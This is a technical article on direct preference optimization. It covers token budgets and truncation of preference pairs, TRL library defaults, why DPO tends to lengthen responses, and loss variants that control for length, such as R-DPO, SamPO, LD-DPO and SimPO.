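Generating shorter responses keeps the prompt, but the new responses need new labels. The LLM-jp-4 pipeline could be adapted for this. It samples four responses to each prompt, has a judge score them, and pairs the best with the worst. Suppose 30% of the responses to a programming prompt are too long, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of the four fit is

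$$1 - 0.3^4 - 4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.92$$

so most prompts would still yield a pair. The responses that fit may be the less thorough ones, though, and the judge can choose only among those. Both responses should be new. If a second model shortened only the overlong one, which is more often the chosen one, the model in training could learn to recognize the second model's style.

Regenerating the responses can't help when the prompt alone fills the token budget. For a long conversation, the developer can remove the same early turns for both responses, after checking that the answer doesn't depend on them. If it does, the developer has to raise the budget or drop the pair.

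### Choosing a rule for the example

If memory allows, the best choice for the invented dataset is to set a budget of 4,096 tokens and drop the pairs that exceed it. Of the 600 pairs that were too long at 2,048 tokens, 480 now fit. If the remaining 120 are 85 programming tasks, 30 summaries and 5 chat pairs, dropping them removes 4.25% of the programming data, 3% of the summaries and almost none of the chat. Doubling the budget again would keep only 110 more pairs.

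If the GPUs can't handle 4,096 tokens, the rule should differ by domain. The 40 overlong chat pairs can be dropped. For programming tasks and summaries, dropping pairs would change what the model learns to do, so it is worth regenerating the responses where the prompt leaves enough room. Truncation is the last resort for these pairs, except when the rejected response repeats itself.

A developer can raise the token budget until no important domain would lose more than a few percent of its pairs, then drop the pairs that are still too long. This threshold is a judgment, because no published experiment seems to have compared all four options on the same data.

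### Budgets in published recipes

Published budgets range from 1,024 tokens to 64K. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) allowed 1,024 tokens in total, with up to 512 for the prompt. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) also used 1,024, for a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. A limit of 2,048 is common. The Allen Institute for AI used it for Tülu 3, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used it to retrain the institute's smallest OLMo 2 model. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same limit for a larger OLMo 2 model and kept only pairs in which both sequences were shorter than the limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used a higher limit of 16K.

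The DPO limit is often half the limit for the fine-tuning stage before it:

| Recipe | Fine-tuning limit | DPO limit |
|---|---|---|
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, main experiments | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | 32K | 16K |
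| *Alignment Pretraining* | 16,384 | 2,048 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 64K | 64K |

Halving the limit makes sense for memory, because DPO processes two sequences where fine-tuning processes one. But the halved limit isn't based on the length of the preference pairs, so a published budget is a poor guide for a different dataset. It isn't reliable even for the same dataset, since *Olmo Hybrid*, Mahadik and colleagues, and *Alignment Pretraining* all used the preference data from Olmo 3 Instruct, with limits of 16K, 4,096 and 2,048 tokens respectively.

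### What the software does by default

Hugging Face's training library, TRL, has a default limit of 1,024 tokens for both DPO and reward model training. The DPO trainer truncates overlong pairs, while the reward model trainer drops a pair if either sequence is too long, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*. With the invented dataset, the reward model would train on 8,200 complete pairs, while DPO would train on those plus 1,800 truncated ones. A comparison of the two methods with default settings would therefore use different data for each. Setting the limit to "None" turns off truncation in the DPO trainer and filtering in the reward model trainer.

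Older versions of TRL had separate limits for the prompt and the response. In their main experiments, Mahadik and colleagues set the prompt limit to 512 of the 4,096 tokens, which left at least 3,584 for the response. TRL kept the end of a longer prompt and cut the same part for both responses, so they still shared a prompt. Hugging Face has since removed the separate limits and advises developers to filter or shorten overlong examples before training, so reproducing the older setup now requires shortening the prompts first.

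TRL has also changed which end of a sequence it keeps by default. Mahadik and colleagues describe the default as "keep_end", but "keep_start" is now the only supported value, and TRL will remove "keep_end" in version 2.0.0. An old script that relied on the default may therefore truncate its data differently after an update.

The maintainers discussed this setting in March and April 2026. On March 25, albertvillanova proposed removing it and always cutting the end. Another maintainer, qgallouedec, looked at how other libraries handle overlong sequences:

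| Library | Handling of overlong sequences |
|---|---|
| torchtune | Removes the end by default, with an option to remove the start |
| OpenRLHF | Truncates, then makes the last token an EOS |
| LLaMA-Factory | Mostly keeps the beginning |
| Axolotl | Mostly follows TRL for DPO, but drops overlong pairs |
| Unsloth | Mostly leaves it to TRL |

Removing the start was rarely the default, and qgallouedec considered it unusual for DPO. But qgallouedec didn't want to rush the change before version 1.0, which came out on March 31 (Hugging Face, *TRL v1.0*, 2026). qgallouedec had already written that dropping overlong examples made more sense, and on April 6 suggested keeping the setting so that it could later offer a "drop" mode. albertvillanova agreed that this would be useful. As of version 1.10.0, the documentation still listed no such mode, so developers who want to drop pairs have to filter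 the dataset themselves.

### Warning signs during training

Pairs whose responses are identical or missing keep a loss of 0.693, but they can be easy to miss in the training log because TRL reports averages, by default every ten steps. In the invented dataset, truncating at 1,024 tokens leaves 300 such pairs, which cap the reward accuracy at 97% and keep the average loss above about 0.021. Truncating at 2,048 tokens leaves only 80 and raises the cap to 99.2%, but few people would notice either limit in a noisy log.

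A more reliable check is to compute the margin of every training pair at two or three checkpoints. A pair with usable text should move away from its starting margin of zero, in either direction. Margins that stay at exactly zero point to identical or missing responses, while small margins that change sign are more likely to come from hard or mislabeled pairs. If reward accuracy is low, counting ties separately from negative margins shows how much of the problem is due to truncation. A NaN in the logged logits, as in jdebaer's report, is another sign of an empty response.

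The average loss does limit how many such pairs there can be. In *Deep-Reporter*, the final loss was 0.024. If that is representative of the whole dataset, at most 0.024 / 0.693, or about 3.5%, of the pairs could have been stuck at 0.693. But a low loss doesn't show that the model learned the intended preference from the other pairs. The chosen examples came from human-curated data and the rejected ones from the model itself, so the model could have reached a low loss partly by recognizing the difference in style.

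Validation loss, measured on pairs held out from training, is also a poor way to choose between budgets. When Mahadik and colleagues compared settings for the learning rate and β across five model sizes, lower validation loss had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with better overall benchmark results, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They didn't vary the token budget. Doing so would make the losses even harder to compare, because truncating the validation pairs at different lengths changes the text on which the loss is measured.

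To detect responses that don't stop, the developer can have the starting model and each checkpoint answer the same few hundred prompts with a generous output limit, then compare how often their responses reach that limit in each domain. An increase doesn't prove that truncation is responsible, since DPO can weaken stopping even when both responses in a pair end with an EOS token. To help separate the causes, the developer can compare two short runs with the same number of pairs and a similar mix of tasks, one using only pairs that fit the budget and the other including truncated pairs, as the original run did. If the model stops normally only when the truncated pairs are left out, truncation is the likely cause.

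## Why DPO tends to make responses longer

DPO can lengthen a model's answers even when every training pair fits the token budget. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) attributes this both to datasets in which longer responses tend to be preferred and to the way DPO itself works. The first cause should affect any method that learns from the same labels. The second comes from DPO's loss, which sums a log-ratio over every token.

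### How a small preference in the data grows

Even a slight preference for length in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose that between two otherwise equal answers, the one with 100 extra tokens wins 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. The ideal DPO model multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), up to a constant. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. The factor is about 1.2 with β at 0.5 and 7.4 with β at 0.05.

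This amplification does not depend on the sum over tokens, since the same formula describes the ideal result of RLHF. If the model learns that reward rises with length, the formula raises the probability of answers longer than any in the dataset, and only the reference model's low probability for such answers keeps them rare.

### The gradient, token by token

Written out by token, the DPO gradient is

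$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that the factor βσ(−*m*) is the same for every token in both responses. The longer response therefore contributes more terms to the gradient, but they aren't weighted more heavily. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the gradient has 400 terms that raise a token's probability and 200 that lower one.

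These terms affect length through the EOS token. When training raises the probability of the actual next token, it lowers the EOS logit at that position, in proportion to the probability the model gave EOS there. That probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence but might be 30% at the end of a paragraph. A long chosen response has several paragraph endings, and training makes the model less likely to stop at each of them. A long rejected response has the opposite effect, making the model more likely to stop early.

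Training on a preference pair pushes the model toward longer responses if the chosen response is the longer of the two, and toward shorter ones if it is the shorter. If a dataset had equal numbers of both kinds of pair and training weighted them equally, the two effects would roughly cancel. Responses therefore grow only if pairs with a longer chosen response are more common in the data or get more weight in the loss.

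### A pair that differs only in length

The weight depends on the margin, and the margin depends on length. Take the same pair and suppose that every token in both responses has a log-ratio of 0.01, meaning that training has made it about 1% more likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is

$$m = 0.1 \times (400 \times 0.01 - 200 \times 0.01) = 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$$

The model treats the two responses identically per token, but its implicit reward gives the chosen one a 55% chance of being better. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the margin becomes −0.2, the chance falls to 45%, and the loss rises from 0.598 to 0.798. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, cites this dependence on length as the reason for averaging the log-ratios instead of adding them.

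### Does DPO favor long responses or short ones?

Published explanations disagree about the direction of the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that longer sequences have lower log-probabilities, so DPO's loss can favor shorter responses. Its discussion of SimPO, a method without a reference model, says both that length normalization prevents a preference for short responses and that the model prefers long ones without it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, argue that DPO encourages verbosity when chosen responses are systematically longer.

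The argument for short responses holds for raw log-probabilities. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 400-token response totals −400 and a 200-token response totals −200, so the shorter one is far more probable. *REFA* (2024) makes this argument about its own loss, which has no reference model.

DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability before comparing responses. In the worked example, the trained model might give each token −0.99 where the reference gives −1. The trained model's totals are then −396 and −198, and subtracting the reference's −400 and −200 leaves 4 and 2. The long response is much less probable but still has the higher reward. The less probable response also has the higher reward in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. There, an explanation of quantum entanglement for a child has a log-probability of −15.3, against −12.8 for a slightly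 shorter textbook definition. Under the reference model, their log-probabilities are −16.1 and −12.5, so with β = 0.1 their implicit rewards are 0.08 and −0.03.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, also start from the low probability of long responses but conclude that DPO favors them. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the less probable response has the larger derivative. A long chosen response is very improbable, so they infer that DPO mostly acts to raise its probability.

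The calculation is correct, but the inference doesn't follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the small probability it was divided by, which cancels the difference. With respect to the log-probabilities, both derivatives have size βσ(−*m*), whatever the lengths. Raheja and Pochhi mistakenly state that these two derivatives are unequal.

The formula therefore has no built-in direction. With equal log-ratios per token, the sign of the log-ratio decides which pair gets the larger margin:

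| Log-ratio per token | Longer response (400 tokens) | Margin | Loss | Weight βσ(−*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | Chosen | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.045 |
| +0.01 | Rejected | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.055 |
| −0.01 | Chosen | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.055 |
| −0.01 | Rejected | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.045 |

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* why the log-ratios are usually negative on the training data. Developers usually train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble text the reference model would write. On such text, the average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence between the two models, so it can't be positive and falls as the trained model moves away from the reference model. Rejected responses usually become less probable too.

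If the tokens in both responses have the same negative log-ratio, extra length lowers the chosen response's reward during training. DPO then gives the pair 22% more weight than it would with the lengths swapped (0.055 against 0.045), and pairs with a longer chosen response teach the model to keep writing. In real pairs, rejected responses generally lose more probability than chosen ones, but length still shifts the weight in the same direction.

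### The first study of length in DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the problem, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were of lengths that rarely occurred there.

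Park and colleagues tried β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and lower values gave longer answers, as the exp(*r*/β) formula predicts. On the dialogue data with β at 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked then, though the answers kept getting longer and the model kept drifting from the reference.

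Park and colleagues then tested whether DPO's implicit reward was correlated with length. The correlation was little or none on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers the DPO models had written themselves. They concluded that the length problem comes from responses unlike the training data, much as it does in RLHF, even though DPO never trains on the model's own answers.

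Some of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is computed. A model tends to write tokens that training has made more likely, so on its own answers the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. A longer answer adds up more of these terms, so the implicit reward would tend to rise with length on such answers even if DPO had learned nothing about length. This makes the correlation weaker evidence than it looks, but the objection doesn't apply to the doubling in answer length.

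*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also notes that longer sequences accumulate more KL divergence, but treats DPO's length bias outside the training data as a structural weakness of the algorithm. Its evidence includes an experiment with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. When the search kept more than five, a DPO model's summaries became extremely long. PPO models showed the same effect, so it isn't specific to DPO's loss.

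Rafailov and colleagues (2024) extended the regression to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained much more of the reward in the smallest model than in the other two, and more in models that stayed closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity to learn, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features such as length. The arithmetic affects all of these models, but it doesn't obviously explain why length explains so much more of the reward in the smallest.

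### Overestimated and underestimated rewards

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute more of the effect to the loss. In their account, DPO overestimates the reward of a long chosen response because that reward sums more terms, and underestimates the reward of a short one even if it is better. They argue that the overestimated pairs contribute more to the gradient, so the model learns to prefer long, plausible answers over short, sound ones.

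The rewards behave this way when log-ratios are positive, as in the first two rows of the table. But an overestimated reward increases the margin, which reduces the weight on every token in the pair. The long chosen response still contributes more terms, so the two effects act in opposite directions.

Later measurements suggest the opposite, that longer responses get lower rewards. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), which introduced D²PO, compared DPO's loss on 1,000 random pairs and found that it was large when the chosen response was longer and small when it was shorter. A large loss means a low margin, so long chosen responses were being underestimated, as negative log-ratios would predict. The plots in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* show the same pattern. During training, the chosen response's log-probability fell relative to the rejected one's when the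 chosen response was longer, and rose when the rejected response was longer. On this evidence, the loss still favors verbosity, because it gives extra weight to pairs whose long chosen responses score too low.

Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment that partly separates the data from the loss. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each, using both ordinary DPO and SamPO, their version of the loss, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.69 before training:

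| Training pairs | DPO | Equal numbers of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

Most of DPO's drop on the second set came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. Equalizing the number of tokens prevented most of the drop on the same pairs, so the sum over tokens must have contributed to it. But benchmark scores don't show whether answers got longer or shorter. The two sets also train opposite preferences about length, so the difference between their results reflects the data as well as the loss.

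### How much longer answers become

The most systematic comparison of lengths before and after plain DPO comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues, who trained six models on UltraFeedback with β at 0.1. The "base" models had first gone through ordinary fine-tuning on chat data. These are average answer lengths in tokens on two sets of test prompts:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: before | After DPO | MT-Bench: before | After DPO |
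|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 170 | 191 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 326 | 368 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 156 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 255 | 323 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 160 | 181 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 359 | 321 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the increases range from 8% to 41%. Qwen2 7B Instruct is the exception on MT-Bench, where its answers became 11% shorter, although they became 17% longer on AlpacaEval 2. The same training can evidently lengthen answers to some prompts and shorten answers to others.

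Results also vary between research teams. Lu and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback. Their Tülu 2 model's answers grew from 262 to 372 tokens on AlpacaEval 2, but their Llama 3 8B Instruct model's answers grew only from 421 to 422. They attribute this to the extensive training Meta had already given the model, yet the same model's answers grew by 21% in the table above. The two teams' starting lengths for this model differ by 95 tokens, so they must have generated or counted the answers differently, and their training settings may also have differed.

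*BA-DPO* reports a newer measurement on the MultiPref data. At 0.5 billion parameters, plain DPO made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, an increase of about a third, to 384.5 tokens. At 8 billion, it made them 68 tokens longer. The smaller increase at 8 billion fits the idea that weaker models rely more on length, but two model sizes are little evidence for a trend.

Longer answers can also be better. Hu and colleagues measured how much DPO raised the Tülu 2 models' win rates on AlpacaEval and on their own length-matched benchmark, where length couldn't help. Most of the gain remained on the length-matched benchmark. It fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13-billion one and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70-billion one.

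### Separating the data from the loss

A researcher can measure how much of the growth in length comes from the data by keeping the loss fixed and changing the labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to this experiment. It compares a model trained on delta-learning pairs with one trained on preferences from GPT-4o, which relabeled the responses. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences gave answers about 200 characters longer. For Olmo 3, changing the pairs with a 100-token filter made answers substantially shorter. Neither result shows how much longer responses would still get if the labels were unrelated to length.

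Experiments that keep the data fixed and change the loss give conflicting evidence about how much of the growth in length the loss causes. In the Tülu 2 experiments, computing the loss over equal numbers of tokens reduced the growth from 110 tokens to 77, which suggests that the sum caused some of it. On MultiPref, the same change made answers longer than plain DPO did.

Summing log-probabilities over tokens can't create a preference for length by itself. If a coin flip decided every label, the average loss would be lowest with all margins at zero, as they already are for the reference model. The loss can add length only while the model is learning something else, by weighting some pairs more heavily than others.

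A full test would cross two datasets with two losses. One dataset would keep its natural length gap. In the other, chosen responses would be longer as often as shorter, by similar amounts, within every domain and with similar differences in quality. One loss would add the log-ratios and the other would average them. Here is what the growth in answer length might look like, with invented numbers:

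| | Natural length gap | Balanced lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 90 tokens | 30 tokens |
| Average over tokens | 50 tokens | 10 tokens |

In this case, balancing the data under plain DPO would remove 60 of the 90 tokens, and averaging the log-ratios on the original data would remove 40. These figures add up to more than 90 because summing the log-ratios amplifies the preference already in the data. Either change would therefore remove some of the same growth, so giving a single percentage for each cause would be misleading.

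The four runs would also need to drift equally far from the reference model, because a lower β lengthens answers by itself. Averaging makes the rewards much smaller, so the same β would have a different effect under each loss. *Limite 1B* uses averaged log-ratios and sets β to 5, fifty times the usual value for plain DPO.

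## Changing the DPO objective to control for length

A developer who can't balance the lengths in the data can change the DPO loss instead. The methods in this section keep the preference pairs and alter only the margin inside the loss. R-DPO and BA-DPO add a term that accounts for the annotators' preference for length. SamPO, LD-DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO change how the tokens of a response add up, so that extra tokens alone have less or no effect on its reward. These four methods leave any annotator preference for long answers in the labels, so the model can still learn it.

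In the example pair from the previous section, the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and every token has a log-ratio of 0.01. With β at 0.1, plain DPO gives this pair a margin of 0.2, or −0.2 if the longer response is the rejected one.

### A charge for every token

Park and colleagues derived R-DPO (regularized DPO) from the same goal as DPO, except that every token costs α. The model maximizes *r* − α|*y*| while staying close to the reference model. The ideal solution has the same form as for DPO, except that the factor exp(*r*/β) becomes exp((*r* − α|*y*|)/β). Solving for the reward gives DPO's implicit reward plus two terms:

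$$r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \alpha |y| + c(x)$$

The last term, *c*(*x*), depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the margin and leaves the R-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The loss correctly adds the length penalty, even though the objective subtracts it. To check this, suppose annotators look only at length, and each extra token raises a response's log-odds of winning by α. The added term then predicts their choices while both implicit rewards are still zero, so the average gradient is zero and the model stays where it started. With a minus sign, the implicit rewards would have to favor length by 2α per token to fit the same labels, and answers would grow even longer than under plain DPO.

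For the 400/200 pair, an α of 0.005 adds 0.005 × 200 = 1 to the margin, raising it from 0.2 to 1.2. The weight βσ(−*m*) drops from 0.045 to 0.023, so the pair changes the model less. If the longer response is the rejected one, the margin becomes −1.2 and the weight rises to 0.077. R-DPO therefore gives the pair 3.3 times as much weight when the shorter response is the chosen one, and 67 times as much at an α of 0.02.

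Park and colleagues tested this on the dialogue and summary data. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the dataset's chosen responses. R-DPO kept answers much closer to the starting model's length. At the same β, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

Plain DPO can keep answers short with a β of 0.5, but that also limits how much the model can change. R-DPO with a lower β produced answers of the same length, with win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The R-DPO models had moved further from the reference model, so a model can change a good deal without becoming wordier.

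Published values of α are a poor guide for new data. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue. For summaries they give 0.05 in one place, and 0.2 and 0.5 in another. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 on UltraFeedback and got answers slightly shorter than the starting models'. But *BA-DPO* reports that on the human judgments in MultiPref, an α of only 0.02 shrank a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length. A judge also scored them below the reference model's answers.

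The right value of α depends on how strongly the labels favor length. In the earlier example, 100 extra tokens raised a response's chance of winning to 52.5%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. An α of 0.001 would cancel that difference.

### Learning the correction from the labels

BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO) replaces the fixed charge with a number that training estimates. The developer declares an attribute, such as being much longer than the other response, and the margin becomes

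$$m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)$$

For length, δ is 1 if a response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ, the strength of the annotators' bias, along with the model. On MultiPref, θ settled at about 0.8 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 8 billion.

With θ at 0.8, the margin of the 400/200 pair is 1.0, close to what R-DPO gives. The two methods differ more on other pairs. For responses of 2,000 and 200 tokens, BA-DPO still adds 0.8, while R-DPO with an α of 0.005 adds 9, which practically removes the pair from training. For responses of 250 and 200 tokens, BA-DPO adds nothing.

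The labels alone can't determine θ. If we raise the reward of every much longer response and lower θ by the same amount, every label's predicted probability stays the same. The data therefore fit equally well whether long answers are better or annotators are biased toward them.

In practice, the training setup allows θ to absorb most of the preference for length before the model does. The implicit rewards and θ all start at zero, but θ has a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the smaller model's own parameters. As a result, BA-DPO pulls answers towards the reference model's length, whether or not that length was good.

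The method also works without annotator identities. On MultiPref, a single shared θ removed about half of the length that DPO had added, while a separate θ for each of the 227 annotators removed only 17%. Randomly assigning the judgments to annotators gave nearly the same result, 16%, so the smaller reduction was unrelated to the annotators themselves and occurred because each separate θ was updated too rarely to move far.

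### Comparing equal amounts of text

SamPO, which Lu and colleagues introduced, draws a random sample of tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute equally many log-ratios. With ℓ for the log-ratio of a single token, the margin is

$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t \in S_w} \ell_t^{\,\text{chosen}} - \sum_{t \in S_l} \ell_t^{\,\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

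In the example, SamPO uses 200 of the 400 tokens in the chosen response and all 200 in the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − 2) = 0, and it would also be 0 if the shorter response had been chosen.

Sampling includes the chosen response's EOS only about half the time but always includes the rejected response's. On average, such a pair therefore lowers the probability of stopping after the rejected response more than it raises the probability of stopping after the chosen one. This is a weaker form of the imbalance that truncation causes, and nobody seems to have measured its effect.

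The results for answer length are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, SamPO produced shorter answers than DPO with both Tülu 2 13B (339 tokens against 372) and Llama 3 8B Instruct (375 against 422). With a Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, SamPO's answers were 113 tokens long against DPO's 250, and the win rate against the starting model was 83% against 74%. But on the Reddit summaries, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54).

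Lu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, which is rare in this literature. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on about 480,000 pairs, and 30 annotators marked its answers to difficult questions as acceptable or incorrect. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The largest gain over DPO was in logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. This is good evidence that SamPO can improve answers, but it doesn't show how their length changed.

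LD-DPO (length-desensitized DPO), from Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter response. If *p* is the shorter length, the reward is

$$\hat r_{\text{LD}}(x,y) = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{\min(p,\,|y|)} \ell_t + \alpha \sum_{t=p+1}^{|y|} \ell_t\right), \qquad p = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

This α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to R-DPO's per-token penalty. When α is 1, the loss is plain DPO. When α is 0.5, the chosen response's first 200 tokens contribute 2 and the remaining 200 contribute 1, so the margin is 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1.

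At an α of 0, LD-DPO ignores everything after token 200. For this pair, that is the same as cutting the chosen response there, which removes its EOS, while the rejected response keeps its own. LD-DPO would then create the imbalance that a developer tries to avoid when choosing a token budget.

That setting wasn't the best in practice. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α from 0.1 to 1. The best was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. The best values for the corresponding base models were 0.1 to 0.2 lower. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 produced most of the reduction in length. Going lower shortened answers only a little more and made them worse, so the ends of the longer responses must contain something useful.

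Here are the averages over all six models that Liu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 length (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 285 | 19.7% | 6.59 |
| DPO | 337 | 21.8% | 6.75 |
| R-DPO | 278 | 22.5% | 6.60 |
| SimPO | 316 | 21.7% | 6.66 |
| SamPO | 316 | 23.0% | 6.70 |
| LD-DPO | 270 | 25.4% | 6.90 |

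LD-DPO did best on all three measures, but Liu and colleagues chose its α separately for each model and report one fixed setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. Picking the best of ten runs raises a score even if the runs differ only by chance. A fair comparison would tune every method equally and run the final test on prompts not used for tuning.

An additional experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct shows that long rejected responses affect answer length as much as long chosen ones. With standard DPO, the model's answers averaged 393 tokens. Down-weighting the extra tokens only in chosen responses reduced the average to 352, down-weighting them only in rejected responses reduced it to 351, and doing both reduced it to 308. This doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' explanation that DPO lengthens answers mainly by raising the probability of long chosen responses. It does fit the weighting argument from the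 previous section. If the extra tokens of a long rejected response have negative log-ratios, they enlarge the margin, so down-weighting them makes the pair train the model more strongly toward the shorter answer.

### Averaging over the tokens

Length-normalized DPO divides each response's implicit reward, which is β times its summed log-ratio, by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

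The average log-ratio in the example is 0.01 for both responses, so the length-normalized margin is 0 at any β. If training raises the chosen response's average to 0.02, plain DPO gives a margin of 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6, while length-normalized DPO with the same β gives 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.001.

This is why normalization needs a larger β. With β at 0.1, the two averages would have to differ by 6 before the margin reached 0.6, and a log-ratio of 6 means a typical token has become about 400 times more probable. Until the margins grow, the weight on every pair stays near its starting value, so training keeps pushing the model away from the reference long after it has learned to tell the responses apart. The smaller gradients don't make up for this, because AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales them. With β at 5, the margin in the example is 0.05, and the weight on each pair falls much sooner.

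For a 250-token response, however, a β of 5 still ties the model less closely to the reference than a β of 0.1 does in plain DPO, because dividing 5 by 250 gives only 0.02 per token. Matching 0.1 at that length would take a β of 25. For a 5,000-token response, a β of 5 corresponds to only 0.001.

Lu and colleagues tried a version that doesn't need a new β. It multiplies the averages by the mean length of the two responses, which is 300 tokens in the example. Tülu 2 gave shorter answers with this version (283 tokens) than with SamPO, but its length-controlled win rate was lower (14.5% against 17.6%). They suggest that averaging hides the variation between tokens.

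SimPO also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model and requires the chosen response to win by a set amount γ:

$$m = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma$$

Suppose the model in training gives every token in the example a log-probability of −0.99. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the margin is 2 × (−0.99 + 0.99) − 1 = −1. The chosen response's average log-probability would have to be 0.5 higher than the rejected response's to bring the margin to zero. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but it also makes the reward depend on how predictable the text was before training. A chosen response full of unusual names starts with a low reward, while its reward under length-normalized DPO would start at zero.

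The table shows the same pair under each objective. The SimPO margin is −1 in both columns because of γ:

| Objective | Settings | Margin if the long response won | Margin if it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| R-DPO | β = 0.1, α = 0.005 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| BA-DPO | β = 0.1, θ = 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| SamPO | β = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| LD-DPO | β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | β = 5 | 0 | 0 |
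| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | −1 | −1 |

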